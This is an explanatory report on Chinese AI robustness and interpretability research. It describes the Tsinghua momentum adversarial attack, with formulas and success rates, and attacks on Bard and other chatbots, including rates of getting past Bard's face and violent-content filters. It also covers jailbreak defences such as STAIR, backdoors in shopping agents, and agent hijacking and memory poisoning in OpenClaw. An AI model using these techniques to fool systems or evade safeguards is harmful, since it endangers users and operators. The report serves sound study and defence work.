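# Chinese research on the robustness and interpretability of AI: what is known and why it is hard to assess from abroad

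## What robustness and interpretability research is, and who does it in China

Robustness and interpretability are two branches of research on machine learning, the kind of artificial intelligence in which a system learns its behaviour from data. Robustness research studies how well such a system keeps working when its inputs are unusual or deliberately manipulated. Interpretability research tries to explain how the system produces its outputs. Chinese universities, state-backed laboratories and companies publish a great deal of both, much of it in English and open to anyone. Foreign readers can usually find the papers, but it is harder for them to find out what purpose the work serves and whether the companies that build China's most capable models use any of it.

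### Robustness

*Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety* (Toner and Acharya, 2022), a study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, traces the best-known image example to a 2014 paper by Christian Szegedy and colleagues. Szegedy's team took pictures that an image classifier had labelled correctly, including a school bus and a white dog, and made changes too small for a person to notice. The classifier then confidently labelled both the bus and the dog "ostrich".

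An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, often imperceptibly, so that a model gets it wrong. The attacker starts from a picture x that the classifier gets right and looks for a change δ, no larger than some small limit ε at any pixel, that makes the classifier get x + δ wrong. If the attacker has the network's parameters, the search is quick, because the attacker can use calculus to find which way to push each pixel to raise the error. Each push is too small to see, but a colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels contains about 150,000 values, and the effects of changing them all add up. Physical alterations can work too. A few innocuous-looking stickers on a stop sign can make a vision system read it as a speed limit sign.

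Most people who test language models look for a different failure, the jailbreak. Developers train these models to refuse certain requests, such as one for instructions for making a nerve agent, and a jailbreak is a prompt that gets the model to answer anyway. Researchers at Shanghai AI Lab, a government-backed laboratory, built a framework that rewrites ordinary requests as computer code, to test whether a model's safety training still holds when the request no longer looks like conversation. *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024), a survey by the Beijing organisation Concordia AI, lists it among the notable Chinese robustness papers of that year. Unlike the changes to the ostrich pictures, a jailbreak can be obvious to anyone reading the prompt and still count, as long as the model complies.

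Adversarial examples and jailbreaks target a model that has already been trained. Data poisoning happens earlier, when an attacker tampers with the training data so that the model learns the wrong thing. A backdoor is a hidden fault, often planted by poisoning, that has no effect until a chosen trigger appears in the input. For example, a shopping agent (a language model that can browse and buy on its own) might behave normally until a request contains a particular word, and then always pick the same brand. Ordinary testing would probably miss this, because the test requests are unlikely to contain the word. Researchers from Peking University and WeChat AI tried several kinds of backdoor attack on language-model agents and, according to *The State of AI Safety in China*, had substantial success against agents that shop on the web or use software tools.

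AI systems can fail without an attacker, as when a driving system trained only on dry roads encounters snow. Engineers call such an input "out of distribution", meaning that it differs from the training data. A claim that a model is robust means little unless it specifies what the model is robust to, because robustness to one kind of problem is weak evidence of robustness to another. A classifier trained to withstand altered pixels may still fail in snow, and may still contain a backdoor. Even a mathematical proof that a system will behave as intended, the strongest kind of result, holds only under the proof's assumptions.

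### Interpretability

Toner and Acharya point out that anyone who has a neural network can easily look inside it, but will find millions or billions of parameters, which are numbers that make no sense to a human reader. The same is true of models with open weights, whose developers let anyone download the parameters. Interpretability researchers try to explain these numbers in roughly three ways.

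Attribution ties a particular output to parts of the input. For example, a researcher can cover a dog's head in a picture with a grey square and see whether the classifier's confidence in "dog" drops. Repeating this across the whole picture produces a map of the parts that mattered. With a language model, the parts are words. The method is easy to apply because it requires no account of what happens between input and output, but for the same reason it can show that the head mattered without showing what the network did with it.

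Researchers in mechanistic interpretability look for features, patterns of internal activity that correspond to something a person can name, and for circuits, the connections through which some features give rise to others. For example, the 2024 Concordia survey describes work by a Peking University laboratory showing that a linear rule, in essence a weighted sum, could recover "belief statuses" from the internal activity of language models. The survey treats this as a sign that the models have some theory of mind, the capacity to keep track of what others believe. Results of this type show that the information is present in the activity, but the model may not use it. To find out, researchers have to change the activity and see whether the output changes too.

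The remaining approach is to design models to be readable from the start, rather than take apart a finished network. The traditional example is a short decision tree, a chain of yes-or-no questions that a person can follow. Ma Yi, a professor at the University of Hong Kong, leads a far more ambitious attempt. It uses a network that resembles the transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, with each layer's function defined mathematically in advance. Few developers will have a reason to switch to a readable model unless it performs about as well as an opaque one.

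### Why a paper's topic does not reveal its motive

People study robustness and interpretability for different reasons. Somebody who fears catastrophic accidents with AI has good reason to study why a sticker can fool a system that reads road signs, and so does every carmaker. A bank might use an attribution method to learn why its model turned down a loan, perhaps because a regulator will ask, while a researcher who worries about deceptive machines might use the same method for a different purpose. Toner and Acharya came across this overlap repeatedly while sorting papers. They left out a large group of papers on "disentanglement", which means training models whose internal parts map more cleanly onto the real world, because researchers often pursue it for reasons other than interpretability, even though interpretability benefits. They also speculate that European interpretability research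 may have grown faster because the European Union's 2016 privacy law raised the prospect of a legal right to an explanation. That motive has nothing to do with dangerous AI, and it would account for a lot of papers.

Chinese chatbots have to refuse politically forbidden questions as well as requests for instructions on making weapons, and a technique that makes refusals harder to break may serve either purpose. Concordia found in 2024 that several influential industry associations had set up projects or committees on AI safety and security, but that these focused mainly on content and data security and much less on risks from the most capable models. The Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security, so the title of a committee or grant isn't enough to tell which one it concerns.

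A large number of Chinese robustness papers is therefore poor evidence of whether many Chinese researchers worry about dangerous AI. A method developed to make a face scanner harder to fool may be exactly what a safety researcher needs, even if the engineer who developed it wasn't thinking about AI safety.

### Who does the work

Concordia's 2024 survey listed eleven key research groups, most of them at universities and most in Beijing or Shanghai. Tsinghua, Peking, Fudan and Shanghai Jiao Tong universities all appear on the list. To qualify, a group needed at least one researcher who had been among the last two or three authors on three or more safety papers about frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time. In computer science, the last authors are usually the people who guided the project. The word "Chinese" can be loose in this context, since the list includes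 Microsoft Research Asia, the regional laboratory of an American company, and a team at ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. Concordia left the ByteDance team off its map of locations because researchers based in the United States had done the relevant work.

Shanghai AI Lab is the leading example of a state-backed laboratory. *Chinese AISI Counterparts*, which compares Chinese bodies with other governments' AI safety institutes, describes the laboratory's main aims as supporting the Chinese AI industry and contributing technical breakthroughs. Safety is not its stated focus, but it runs OpenCompass, a widely used platform for testing models that includes a benchmark of robustness to adversarial attack. ChinaTalk's 2026 article *China’s AI Safety Money Problem* reports that the laboratory has a dedicated programme on safety and trustworthiness and accounts for roughly one in ten papers in Concordia's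 database of Chinese frontier-safety research. The laboratory also develops its own family of language models, InternLM.

The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT) is a large think tank inside the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology. Its influence comes less from research papers than from its position between the ministry and the industry. *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*, an issue of ChinAI, a newsletter that translates Chinese writing on AI, describes a round of safety assessments that companies register for. CAICT also belongs to the China AI Safety and Development Association, a network of existing institutions that presents itself abroad as China's counterpart to the British and American AI safety institutes. In *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025) concluded that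 the association did not appear to be set up to test frontier models independently, and that its main function was to represent China in international discussions.

Companies are the hardest to assess. Some, including ByteDance and Alibaba, publish research as a university group would, but they disclose less about tests of their own products. The research firm SemiAnalysis examined 857 models that nine leading Chinese developers released between 2021 and mid-September 2026. It found a published safety result for 31 of them (3.6 per cent), and only nine of those had a result available by launch day. The Indian Express' *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases* notes that SemiAnalysis gave no comparable count for American developers and that the companies may have run tests in private. The figures therefore measure disclosure rather than the amount of testing.

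Independent non-profit organisations do much of this work in the United States and Britain but are nearly absent in China. ChinaTalk attributes this more to a lack of money than to indifference. Chinese law places charities under the leadership of the Communist Party and requires foreign non-profits to register an office or work through an approved Chinese partner, supervised by the public-security authorities. Domestic giving is small (about $21 billion in 2023, against $557 billion in the United States) and goes mostly to causes such as health and education. A Chinese researcher who wants to study catastrophic risk will therefore usually need a post at a university, state laboratory or company, all of which have other aims for the research. This is another reason not to infer motives from titles. A proposal to make image classifiers more robust could come from a researcher worried about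 catastrophic risk or from one with other aims, since both would apply to the same funders.

### Concordia AI and the picture in 2023

Much of what English-language readers know about this research comes from Concordia AI. SCAI's *Brian Tse* (2025), a conference biography of Concordia's founder, describes the organization as a Beijing-based social enterprise for AI safety and governance. Tse is also an affiliate of the Centre for the Governance of AI. Concordia has published its survey, *State of AI Safety in China*, every year from 2023 to 2026. It also maintains a database of papers, runs a platform that scores models for risk, and publishes a newsletter, *AI Safety in China*.

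Concordia has considerable reach. Tse handed the 2023 survey to fellow attendees at the British government's AI Safety Summit, and Concordia briefed more than a dozen organisations on it, including the Brookings Institution and Google DeepMind. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists Concordia's Kwan Yee Ng as a contributor, and ChinaTalk's figure for Shanghai AI Lab comes from Concordia's database. When two English-language accounts of Chinese safety research agree, it helps to check whether both rely on Concordia, because if they do, their agreement adds no independent evidence.

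Concordia's paper database covers only frontier models and AI for scientific research, and the 2024 survey acknowledges that this excludes "many safety-relevant papers researching smaller models". The database therefore underrepresents Chinese interpretability research in particular, because much of it uses smaller models.

Concordia wrote a risk-management framework for frontier models with Shanghai AI Lab, so it collaborates with an institution whose output it surveys. *Chinese AI*, The Cognitive Revolution's notes to a podcast interview with Tse, and AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* both report the partnership. Tse has also argued in *Time* that China takes AI safety seriously and that the United States must do so too, so he has a public position on a question that his surveys help to answer.

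None of this shows that Concordia slants its findings, and some evidence suggests it doesn't. The Cognitive Revolution's *Nathan Goes to China* reports that Concordia's platform, which covers 47 frontier models, rates those of OpenAI and Anthropic as safer than the Chinese ones. An organisation trying to flatter Chinese developers would be unlikely to publish that. Adam Gleave of FAR.AI, a research group outside China, reached the same ranking through his own work on jailbreaks. Concordia also publishes its list of papers and its selection rules, so sceptics can read the papers and judge for themselves. Relying on Concordia is still a reason to consult the originals where they exist, and to use monitors such as ChinAI that work directly from Chinese documents.

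In its October 2023 survey, Concordia judged that Chinese laboratories had done internationally notable research on robustness, and that several had explored interpretability extensively, particularly in computer vision, the branch of AI that deals with images. More than a year earlier, Toner and Acharya had found from citation data that Chinese researchers had taken up interpretability with much less enthusiasm than robustness. Their study did not draw on Concordia's database, so the agreement between the two is some evidence that the imbalance is real. In May 2024, Concordia still called the robustness work strong and found research on the inner workings of frontier models relatively lacking.

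That is a reasonable starting picture, but it is old for this field. By 2026, Concordia's newsletter was listing Chinese papers on mechanistic interpretability, for instance in *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*. A judgment about a whole country's research is also too broad to check directly. It can be tested against the work on adversarial attacks at Tsinghua, on explaining neural networks at Shanghai Jiao Tong, and on the internal workings of language models at Fudan and Alibaba, some of which is recent enough to change it.

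## Adversarial robustness research at Tsinghua University

A group in Tsinghua University's computer science department has published on adversarial examples since at least 2017. Zhu Jun and Dong Yinpeng have co-written most of the papers, and Zhang Bo is the group's senior figure. The group began with image classifiers, moved on to chatbots that accept pictures, and by 2025 was training language models to withstand jailbreaks. It writes in English and often releases its code, so a foreign reader can check much of the work by running the code.

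### The momentum attack

An attacker who wants to fool a commercial system rarely has its parameters. Researchers call such a system a black box, and call a model a white box if the attacker has its parameters. The attacker can alter a picture until it fools a white-box substitute, called a surrogate, and then show the same picture to the target. If the target also gets it wrong, the adversarial example has "transferred". This often happens, because models trained for the same task learn similar boundaries between categories.

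In 2017 an attacker had to choose between images that reliably fooled the surrogate model they were made on and images that transferred better to other models. The fast gradient sign method calculates once which direction to change each pixel, then changes it by the full limit ε. Its images transfer moderately well but often fail even on the surrogate, because a direction calculated at the starting point may be wrong further away. The iterative version takes many small steps and recalculates the direction after each one. It fools the surrogate almost every time but transfers worse, because it overfits to the quirks of that one model's decision boundary, much as a model can overfit its training data.

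Dong, Liao and colleagues (2017), in *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum*, which appeared at a leading computer vision conference in 2018, gave the iterative method a memory. At each step t the attacker computes

g(t+1) = μ·g(t) + ∇J(x(t)) / ‖∇J(x(t))‖₁

x(t+1) = x(t) + α·sign(g(t+1))

x(t) is the current picture and J is the model's error on it. The gradient ∇J gives, for each pixel, how fast the error rises as the pixel's value increases. Raw gradients vary a lot in size, so each is divided by the sum of its absolute values to put every step on the same scale. The decay factor μ sets how much of the earlier gradients to keep. The sign function keeps only the direction, and each pixel then moves by a small fixed amount α, equal to ε divided by the number of steps. With μ = 0, this is the old iterative method. With μ = 1, which worked best in the experiments, g is the sum of all the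 scaled gradients so far. Because only the sign of g matters, averaging them would give the same result.

Suppose one pixel's gradients over five steps are +3, +2, −1, +2 and −1. The old method moves the pixel up, up, down, up and down, for a net gain of one step. With momentum, the running totals are 3, 5, 4, 6 and 5, which are all positive, so the pixel moves up five times. The negative gradients may come from an irregularity in the surrogate's decision boundary that no other model shares. A running total tends to cancel them and preserve the consistent direction, which is more likely to reflect something the models have in common.

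The experiments fit this account. Successive steps pointed in more similar directions with momentum than without it. When Dong and colleagues raised the number of steps from one to ten, the old method's success on unseen models gradually fell, while the momentum attack's success stayed high. They also mention that part of the gain may come from using more of the permitted distortion, because steadier steps add up to a larger total change, as with the pixel that moved five steps instead of one.

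The main test used 1,000 photographs from ImageNet, a standard image collection, all of which the models classified correctly. The attacks could change each pixel by at most 16 on a scale of 0 to 255. The table gives the percentage of attacks that succeeded when the altered images were generated using a model called Inception v3.

| Method | Inception v3 (surrogate) | Inception v4 | Inception-ResNet v2 | ResNet-152 | Inception-ResNet v2, defended |
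|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One step | 72.3 | 28.2 | 26.2 | 25.3 | 4.8 |
| Ten steps | 100.0 | 22.8 | 19.9 | 16.2 | 4.1 |
| Ten steps with momentum | 100.0 | 48.8 | 48.0 | 35.6 | 7.8 |

Momentum more than doubled the ten-step attack's success rate on each of the undefended targets. The new attack still failed more than nine times in ten on the model in the last column, which had gone through adversarial training. In this method, developers add adversarial examples to the training data so that the model learns to resist them.

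Using several surrogates at once helped much more. Dong and colleagues averaged the raw scores of three models, attacked the average, and tested the resulting pictures on a held-out fourth model. The success rate ranged from 69.6 per cent on ResNet-152 to 87.9 per cent on Inception v3, compared with 43.5 and 72.1 per cent without momentum. With six surrogates, they fooled the three defended models, which they believed were the most robust ImageNet models then available, between 23.3 and 40.3 per cent of the time. In their view, adding surrogates helps an adversarial example transfer for the same reason that adding training data helps a model generalise.

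An independently run contest provided better evidence. At the 2017 NIPS conference (now NeurIPS), organisers supplied 5,000 images, ran every team's altered versions through every team's defence, and scored the results. The Tsinghua entry beat other teams' defences to win both attack tracks, one for causing any error and one for causing a particular error chosen by the organisers.

The 2017 momentum attack is now a standard starting point. *Optimizing the Adversarial Perturbation with a Momentum-based Adaptive Matrix* (2025) applies a new way of scaling perturbations to several momentum attacks, including the original, and reports higher average success on all the models tested. The 2017 attack is no longer the strongest of its kind, but researchers were still comparing their work with it in 2025.

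### The 2020 benchmark

Researchers can make their own defence look strong, sometimes unintentionally, by testing it on weak attacks. To address this problem, *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (Dong, Fu and colleagues, 2019), published at the same vision conference in 2020, tested 15 attacks against 16 models, most of them defended. Half the models classified small images from the CIFAR-10 dataset, and half classified ImageNet photographs.

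Earlier papers had usually reported accuracy at one chosen ε. Dong and colleagues plotted accuracy across the whole range of ε, and separately against the number of steps or queries the attacker was allowed. Results at a single ε can mislead because the ranking of models can change with ε. On CIFAR-10, for example, the adversarially trained model TRADES was more accurate under attack than another, PGD-AT, when ε was 0.05 (with pixel values running from 0 to 1), but less accurate when ε was 0.15.

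The choice of attack mattered even more. At ε = 8/255, the iterative attack reduced an ordinary network's accuracy from 92.6 per cent to zero and that of TRADES from 84.9 to 56.8 per cent. RSE, a defence that adds random noise inside the network, was only 23.5 per cent accurate under the same attack. But when the attacker lacked the parameters and had to estimate the gradient from the model's output scores, RSE was 79.7 per cent accurate, the best result of the eight models, because its noise made the estimates useless. RSE would look better than TRADES on that test alone, even though TRADES was more robust against an attacker with access to the parameters.

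Adversarial training was the strongest defence overall, though it required more computation and usually reduced accuracy on ordinary pictures. The group also found that its own earlier momentum attack transferred no better on CIFAR-10 than the plain iterative attack it was meant to improve on. The momentum attack did transfer better on ImageNet, and the group suggests that larger pictures give the plain attack more room to overfit. Someone who had read only the 2017 paper would have expected the advantage to be general.

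### Google's Bard and three other chatbots

By 2023 the obvious targets were chatbots that could describe a picture. In *How Robust is Google's Bard to Adversarial Image Attacks?*, Dong, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested four commercial ones without access to their parameters. The method follows from the 2017 work. Such a chatbot normally has a vision encoder, which turns the picture into a list of numbers that the language model uses to write its answer. The researchers took three public encoders as surrogates and altered each picture to change its numbers as much as possible. If the commercial encoder resembled the public ones, its numbers would change too, and the chatbot would describe the picture incorrectly.

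The researchers used 100 images from the 2017 competition and the same limit of 16 on the 255 scale. An attack counted as a success only if the chatbot got the main object wrong, as when Bard described a panda's face as a woman's. Errors of colour, number or background did not count.

| System | Main object wrong (%) | Picture refused (%) | Main object wrong without attack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
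| Bard (Google) | 22 | 5 | 0 |
| Bing Chat (Microsoft) | 26 | 30 | 2 |
| GPT-4V (OpenAI) | 45 | 0 | 0 |
| ERNIE Bot (Baidu) | 86 | 0 | 4 |

Attacks again transferred better when they were built using several models. In a smaller trial with 20 images, no single encoder produced more than one image that fooled Bard, while all three together produced four. A different attack, which tried to make the surrogate models output a chosen sentence, succeeded on Bard only 10 per cent of the time. The researchers think this is because commercial language models differ from public ones more than vision encoders do.

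They also tried to get past two filters that made Bard reject pictures, one for faces and one for violent and pornographic images. On small photographs of celebrities, the face filter missed 8 per cent of the altered pictures, and 38 per cent when the researchers doubled the permitted change. On large portraits, it missed 4 per cent, and 7 per cent with the doubled change. In *Attack Bard*, the study's public code repository, Dong (2023) gives a success rate of 36 per cent against the filter for violent and pornographic images.

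The order of the four systems needs careful interpretation. Bard and Bing Chat differ by four pictures in a hundred, which could easily be chance. Bing Chat also refused 30 of the pictures and got 26 of the other 70 wrong, or 37 per cent. Whether that makes it safer than Bard depends on how much a user minds being refused. ERNIE Bot's 86 per cent is far too high to be chance, but the success of a transfer attack depends partly on how closely the target resembles the surrogates. ERNIE Bot may have had a weak vision component or one unusually like the public encoders, and the test cannot distinguish between these explanations.

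Researchers at a leading state university tested ERNIE Bot, a flagship Chinese product, alongside three American ones, found it by far the weakest, and published the figure in English under their own names. This is evidence against the idea that Chinese academics publish only the failures of foreign systems, although one case can't establish how often they are free to publish the failures of Chinese ones. The study also doesn't show whether Baidu fixed anything afterwards.

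Foreign coverage reported the ranking but misdescribed the method. The Decoder, a technology news site, described the attack that steers a model towards a chosen sentence as a way to get answers to requests the models should have refused. In the paper, it is another way to make the model's description wrong. The paper was free to read, so anyone could have caught the error.

The numbers are now a poor guide to current products. The researchers ran the main tests in September 2023, on a version of Bard that Google had updated in July, and added GPT-4V in October. Google has since replaced Bard with Gemini. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) still cites the 22 per cent figure as a sign that sophisticated closed models "remain vulnerable". Current models may well be vulnerable, but a figure from 2023 can't show that. Dong's repository provides the pictures for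 people to try on other models, but a good score would prove little, because an attacker today would build new pictures using newer surrogates.

### Training a language model to think before it refuses

Most safety training teaches a language model to refuse immediately, and if a jailbreak gets the model past the initial refusal, the model tends to keep answering. In *STAIR*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tried to train models to work out what a request would lead to before answering. They started with two small open-weight models, Meta's Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters) and Alibaba's Qwen 2 (7 billion).

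They began by having GPT-4o rewrite a set of answers as numbered reasoning steps followed by a final reply, and trained the models to copy the format. Next, each model generated its own training material. For a given request it wrote several possible next steps, continued them to a final reply, and graded the reply for helpfulness (H) and safety (S), each between −1 and 1. The grades combine into a single reward:

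R = S·H + 2S

This equals S × (H + 2), and since H + 2 lies between 1 and 3, the reward is positive for every safe reply and negative for every unsafe one. A safe refusal with S = 1 and H = −0.5 earns 1.5. Detailed help with something dangerous, with S = −1 and H = 1, earns −3. A useless answer to the same dangerous request earns −1, so a more helpful unsafe reply earns a lower reward. The program passes each reward back to the reasoning steps that led to it, and training makes the model favour the better step over the worse one. The researchers repeated this for three rounds, each time using data from the latest version of the model.

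StrongReject, a public test, scores replies to harmful requests from 0 to 1, with higher scores for better resistance. Averaged over two established jailbreak methods, Llama's score rose from 0.41 to 0.88 and Qwen's from 0.38 to 0.85. Llama scored 0.73 with the best competing training method. A model can get a high safety score by refusing everything, so the results for ordinary requests matter too. On a test that compares a model's answers with GPT-4's, Llama's win rate rose from 25.6 to 38.7 per cent. Qwen also improved on this test, but its score on school mathematics fell slightly, from 87.5 to 85.8 per cent.

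Reasoning alone did not produce the gain. When the researchers told the untrained Llama to think step by step, its score fell slightly to 0.38. They also tested small open models that other developers had trained to reason, and most of these failed on plainly harmful requests even without a jailbreak. Zhang and colleagues then reproduced, as closely as they could, OpenAI's published method, deliberative alignment, in which a model reasons over a written safety policy. They applied it to a small model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, which scored 0.98 on plain requests but only 0.58 under one of the jailbreak methods, compared with 0.79 for the STAIR version of Llama. The reproduction used fewer resources than OpenAI would have, so it is weak evidence against the original method.

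The comparison with commercial models is the claim most likely to be repeated. With extra computation to search for a better answer, the small Llama averaged 0.94, level with Anthropic's Claude 3.5, while GPT-4o scored 0.38. All of these models are now old. The more lasting problem is that STAIR's high scores against two established jailbreaks do not show how it would do against someone who had read the paper and set out to mislead its reasoning. The group had pointed out in its own image benchmark that a fair test of a defence includes an attacker who knows how it works and designs around it.

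### Agent security in 2026

An AI agent that misreads a web page may send an email or delete a file, whereas a chatbot that misreads a picture just gives a wrong answer. This risk became a public issue in China in early 2026 with the rapid spread of OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can remember past sessions and operate other software for the user. In mid-March the national cybersecurity emergency team warned of agent hijacking, in which hidden instructions in a web page lead the agent to leak data. According to AI Safety in China, the researchers who responded included a team from Tsinghua and Ant Group, the company behind the payment service Alipay.

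*Taming OpenClaw* (2026) divides the agent's operation into five stages: initialisation, input, inference, decision and execution. It sorts the threats by stage and examines defences for each. It covers all five because an attack can enter at one stage and do its damage at another. For example, a malicious add-on installed at the start could plant a false note in the agent's memory, and the agent might act on it days later while doing an unrelated job. A filter that checks only what the user types would not detect this attack.

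Some of these threats already existed outside the laboratory. *Uncovering Security Threats and Architecting Defenses in Autonomous Agents* (2026), a case study of OpenClaw by researchers at Beihang University in Beijing, refers to a catalogued flaw in how the software handled web addresses and to criminals who used its add-ons to spread password-stealing malware for Macs.

A classification of threats is harder to assess than a success rate because there is no experiment to rerun. A reader can ask whether it omits a type of attack, but only experiments can show how much protection the proposed defences give when combined. The Tsinghua name can mislead here too, because the university has many laboratories. Its name on the framework is no reason to credit the work to Zhu Jun's group or to treat it as a continuation of that group's research.

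### What an outsider can check

Robustness is the easiest part of Chinese AI safety research to judge from abroad, mainly because a claim to have fooled a model is concrete. The researchers state the permitted change, the images and the success rate, and anyone with the code can repeat the test. The group released the code for its two winning competition entries and for the Bard attack. There is no such agreed test for whether an explanation of a neural network is correct. Language is rarely an obstacle, since the group publishes at the same conferences as its foreign rivals. It also shares some of their sponsors. The momentum paper has a co-author at Intel's Chinese laboratory and acknowledges support from Nvidia, Microsoft Research Asia and Chinese state science funds.

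Researchers can also compare defences on *RobustBench*, a public leaderboard that Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) set up at universities in Germany, Switzerland and the United States. It tests image classifiers with AutoAttack, a fixed set of attacks, some with access to the model's parameters and some without. In an earlier large study, almost every defence proved less robust under AutoAttack than its original paper had reported. The leaderboard has results for more than 120 models, and it tests Chinese teams' defences with the same attacks as everyone else's.

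The leaderboard ranks models rather than countries, so anyone using it to assess Chinese research has to check who produced each entry and decide which ones count as Chinese. *A Comprehensive Study on Robustness of Image Classification Models* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2023), the Tsinghua group's larger follow-up to its benchmark, has authors from two universities, the Chinese Academy of Sciences, two other research laboratories, Alibaba and a start-up. A high rank for one of its models therefore could not be credited to any single institution. Rankings also change whenever someone submits a stronger model.

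A high rank on RobustBench is a limited measure of robustness research. The benchmark covers only image classification, so it does not measure robustness in agents or against jailbreaks. Its main tables use a fixed ε, and the crossover between TRADES and PGD-AT shows that a different ε can reverse the order of two defences. It also restricts the types of model that can be entered. Because it ranks defences, the momentum attack, the group's best-known result, cannot be an entry. The entries are models that researchers chose to submit, and they may have nothing in common with the systems that Chinese companies run in cameras, cars or banks.

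That last gap is widest for RealAI, the start-up in Liu and colleagues' author list, a Tsinghua spin-off that works on AI security. One of its staff co-wrote the 2020 benchmark, its name appears on the Bard study, and four of STAIR's ten authors, including Zhu Jun and Dong Yinpeng, give it as an affiliation, so the company probably knows these methods well. The papers do not describe RealAI's contribution to them, its products or its customers. If it tests a bank's face-recognition system, the public doesn't learn the attack success rate before or after the work, or whether the bank acted on the result. A company that earns money from AI security also benefits when research shows that AI systems are easy to break. Others could check the Bard figures, so this interest is no reason to doubt them, but it does justify asking for the same evidence about RealAI's own products.

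## Explaining neural networks through interactions: Zhang Quanshi's group at Shanghai Jiao Tong University

Zhang Quanshi's group at Shanghai Jiao Tong University explains a neural network by hiding parts of its input and recording how the output changes. It then calculates which combinations of words or image regions jointly affect the result. The group's central claim is that a short list of these combinations accounts for almost everything a trained network does with a given input. Mechanistic interpretability, the approach best known in American laboratories, instead looks for features and circuits inside the network.

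Zhang first tried training networks to be interpretable. A convolutional network recognises pictures by sliding small pattern detectors, called filters, across them. In an ordinary network, most filters have no clear meaning. *Interpretable Convolutional Neural Networks* (2017) added a term to the training objective that pushes each filter in the upper layers towards detecting a single part of an object, such as an animal's head. Nobody has to label the parts, because training determines which part each filter detects. *Interpretable CNNs for Object Classification* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2019) reported that the method worked on several standard networks. The method requires retraining an existing network, whereas the later work on interactions applies to one that is already trained.

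### How the method works

Suppose a model scores how positive a phrase is. It gives "not bad" +1, "not" alone −1, "bad" alone −2, and 0 when both words are hidden. The interaction of a set of inputs S is

I(S) = Σ (−1)^(|S|−|T|) · v(T), summed over every subset T of S

where v(T) is the model's output when only the inputs in T are visible, and |S| is the number of inputs in S. The formula takes the output for the whole set and removes whatever its smaller subsets already explain:

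I(not) = −1 − 0 = −1

I(bad) = −2 − 0 = −2

I(not, bad) = 1 − (−1) − (−2) + 0 = +4

The three interactions add up to +1, the model's full output. The +4 is the part that appears only when both words are present.

The economist John Harsanyi published the formula in 1963, in work on how players in a game should divide the gains from cooperating. The Shapley value, a popular attribution method that also comes from game theory, gives each input its own effect plus an equal share of every joint effect it is part of. In this example, "not" gets −1 + 2 = +1 and "bad" gets −2 + 2 = 0. Without the separate interactions, these two scores could suggest that "bad" made no difference, although hiding it changes the output from +1 to −1.

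When part of an input is hidden, the model's output still equals its output for a blank input plus the sum of the interactions whose members are all visible. The group calls this "universal matching". It is true of any function, so it is not a discovery about neural networks. Ten inputs can be visible or hidden in 1,024 combinations. The formula converts the model's outputs for those combinations into 1,024 other numbers from which the outputs can be recovered, and it would do the same for a table of random numbers.

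In *Does a Neural Network Really Encode Symbolic Concepts?*, Li and Zhang (2023) raised this problem themselves. Earlier papers by the group had called interactions "concepts" learned by the network, but Li and Zhang warned that I(S) might be "just a mathematical transformation". They therefore looked for properties that an arbitrary table would lack. Only a few interactions should matter for any one input, and the same ones should appear in other inputs and other networks.

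Later versions of the method add OR interactions, which take effect when at least one member is visible. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) gives the example "The service was terrible and the food was awful", where either "terrible" or "awful" alone makes the review negative. If the score is −1 with either word and still −1 with both, the original formula needs three interactions (−1, −1 and +1) to express this, while a single OR interaction of −1 is enough.

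### How few interactions matter

Li and Zhang trained networks on tables, images and three-dimensional scans, and counted an interaction as salient if it was more than 5 per cent of the size of the largest one. They found about 20 to 80 salient interactions per input. In *Mathematical Principles and Experimental Discoveries of the Emergence of Symbolic Patterns* (2026), Zhang, Ren and Lou extended the count to language models from the Qwen, DeepSeek and Phi families, with up to 14 billion parameters. They chose ten words or phrases from each prompt and hid every combination of them. Across all the networks tested, including image models, the average number of salient interactions ranged from 10.2 to 79.1, and larger models did not have noticeably more than smaller ones.

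They then reconstructed the outputs using only the 100 largest interactions for each input, which accounted for 99.7 per cent of the variation in the outputs. This is impressive, but the procedure favours short lists. Allowing both AND and OR interactions makes about twice as many possible interactions as outputs, so many different lists fit equally well. The program picks the list with the smallest total effect, which tends to set most interactions to zero. The researchers also measured the fit on the same partly hidden inputs they had used to calculate the interactions. The result therefore shows that the outputs can be compressed about ten to one, not that the interactions predict new cases. Random outputs would not compress nearly as well, so the result does show some regularity in the networks.

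The group has also tried to prove that interactions must be few. Ren, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *Where We Have Arrived in Proving the Emergence of Sparse Interaction Primitives*, start from three assumptions:

- Interactions among more than some number M of inputs have no effect.
- The model's average score never falls as more inputs become visible.
- The average score does not collapse when inputs disappear. With m′ of m inputs still visible, it stays at or above (m′/m)^p of its earlier level, for some constant p.

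If p is 1, for example, hiding half the inputs can cost at most half the average score. From these assumptions Ren and colleagues derive a limit on the number of salient interactions among any k of the n inputs. It is roughly proportional to

n^(p+δ) / (τ·|η|)

Here δ is a correction term, τ is the size at which an interaction counts as salient, and η is the share of the effects that remains after positive and negative ones cancel. As n grows, this limit usually rises far more slowly than the number of possible combinations.

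They checked the assumptions on 1,000 sentences with three language models. The average score rose steadily as more words became visible, as the second assumption requires, for 85 to 90 per cent of the sentences, and p was mostly between 0.9 and 1.5. The models had about 29 to 51 salient interactions on average, out of 1,024 possible, while the theorem allowed 184 to 293. Sentences that broke the second assumption had more interactions, but still averaged only 43 to 80. The phrase "not bad" breaks this assumption because its average score falls from 0 with no words visible to −1.5 with one, then rises to +1 with both.

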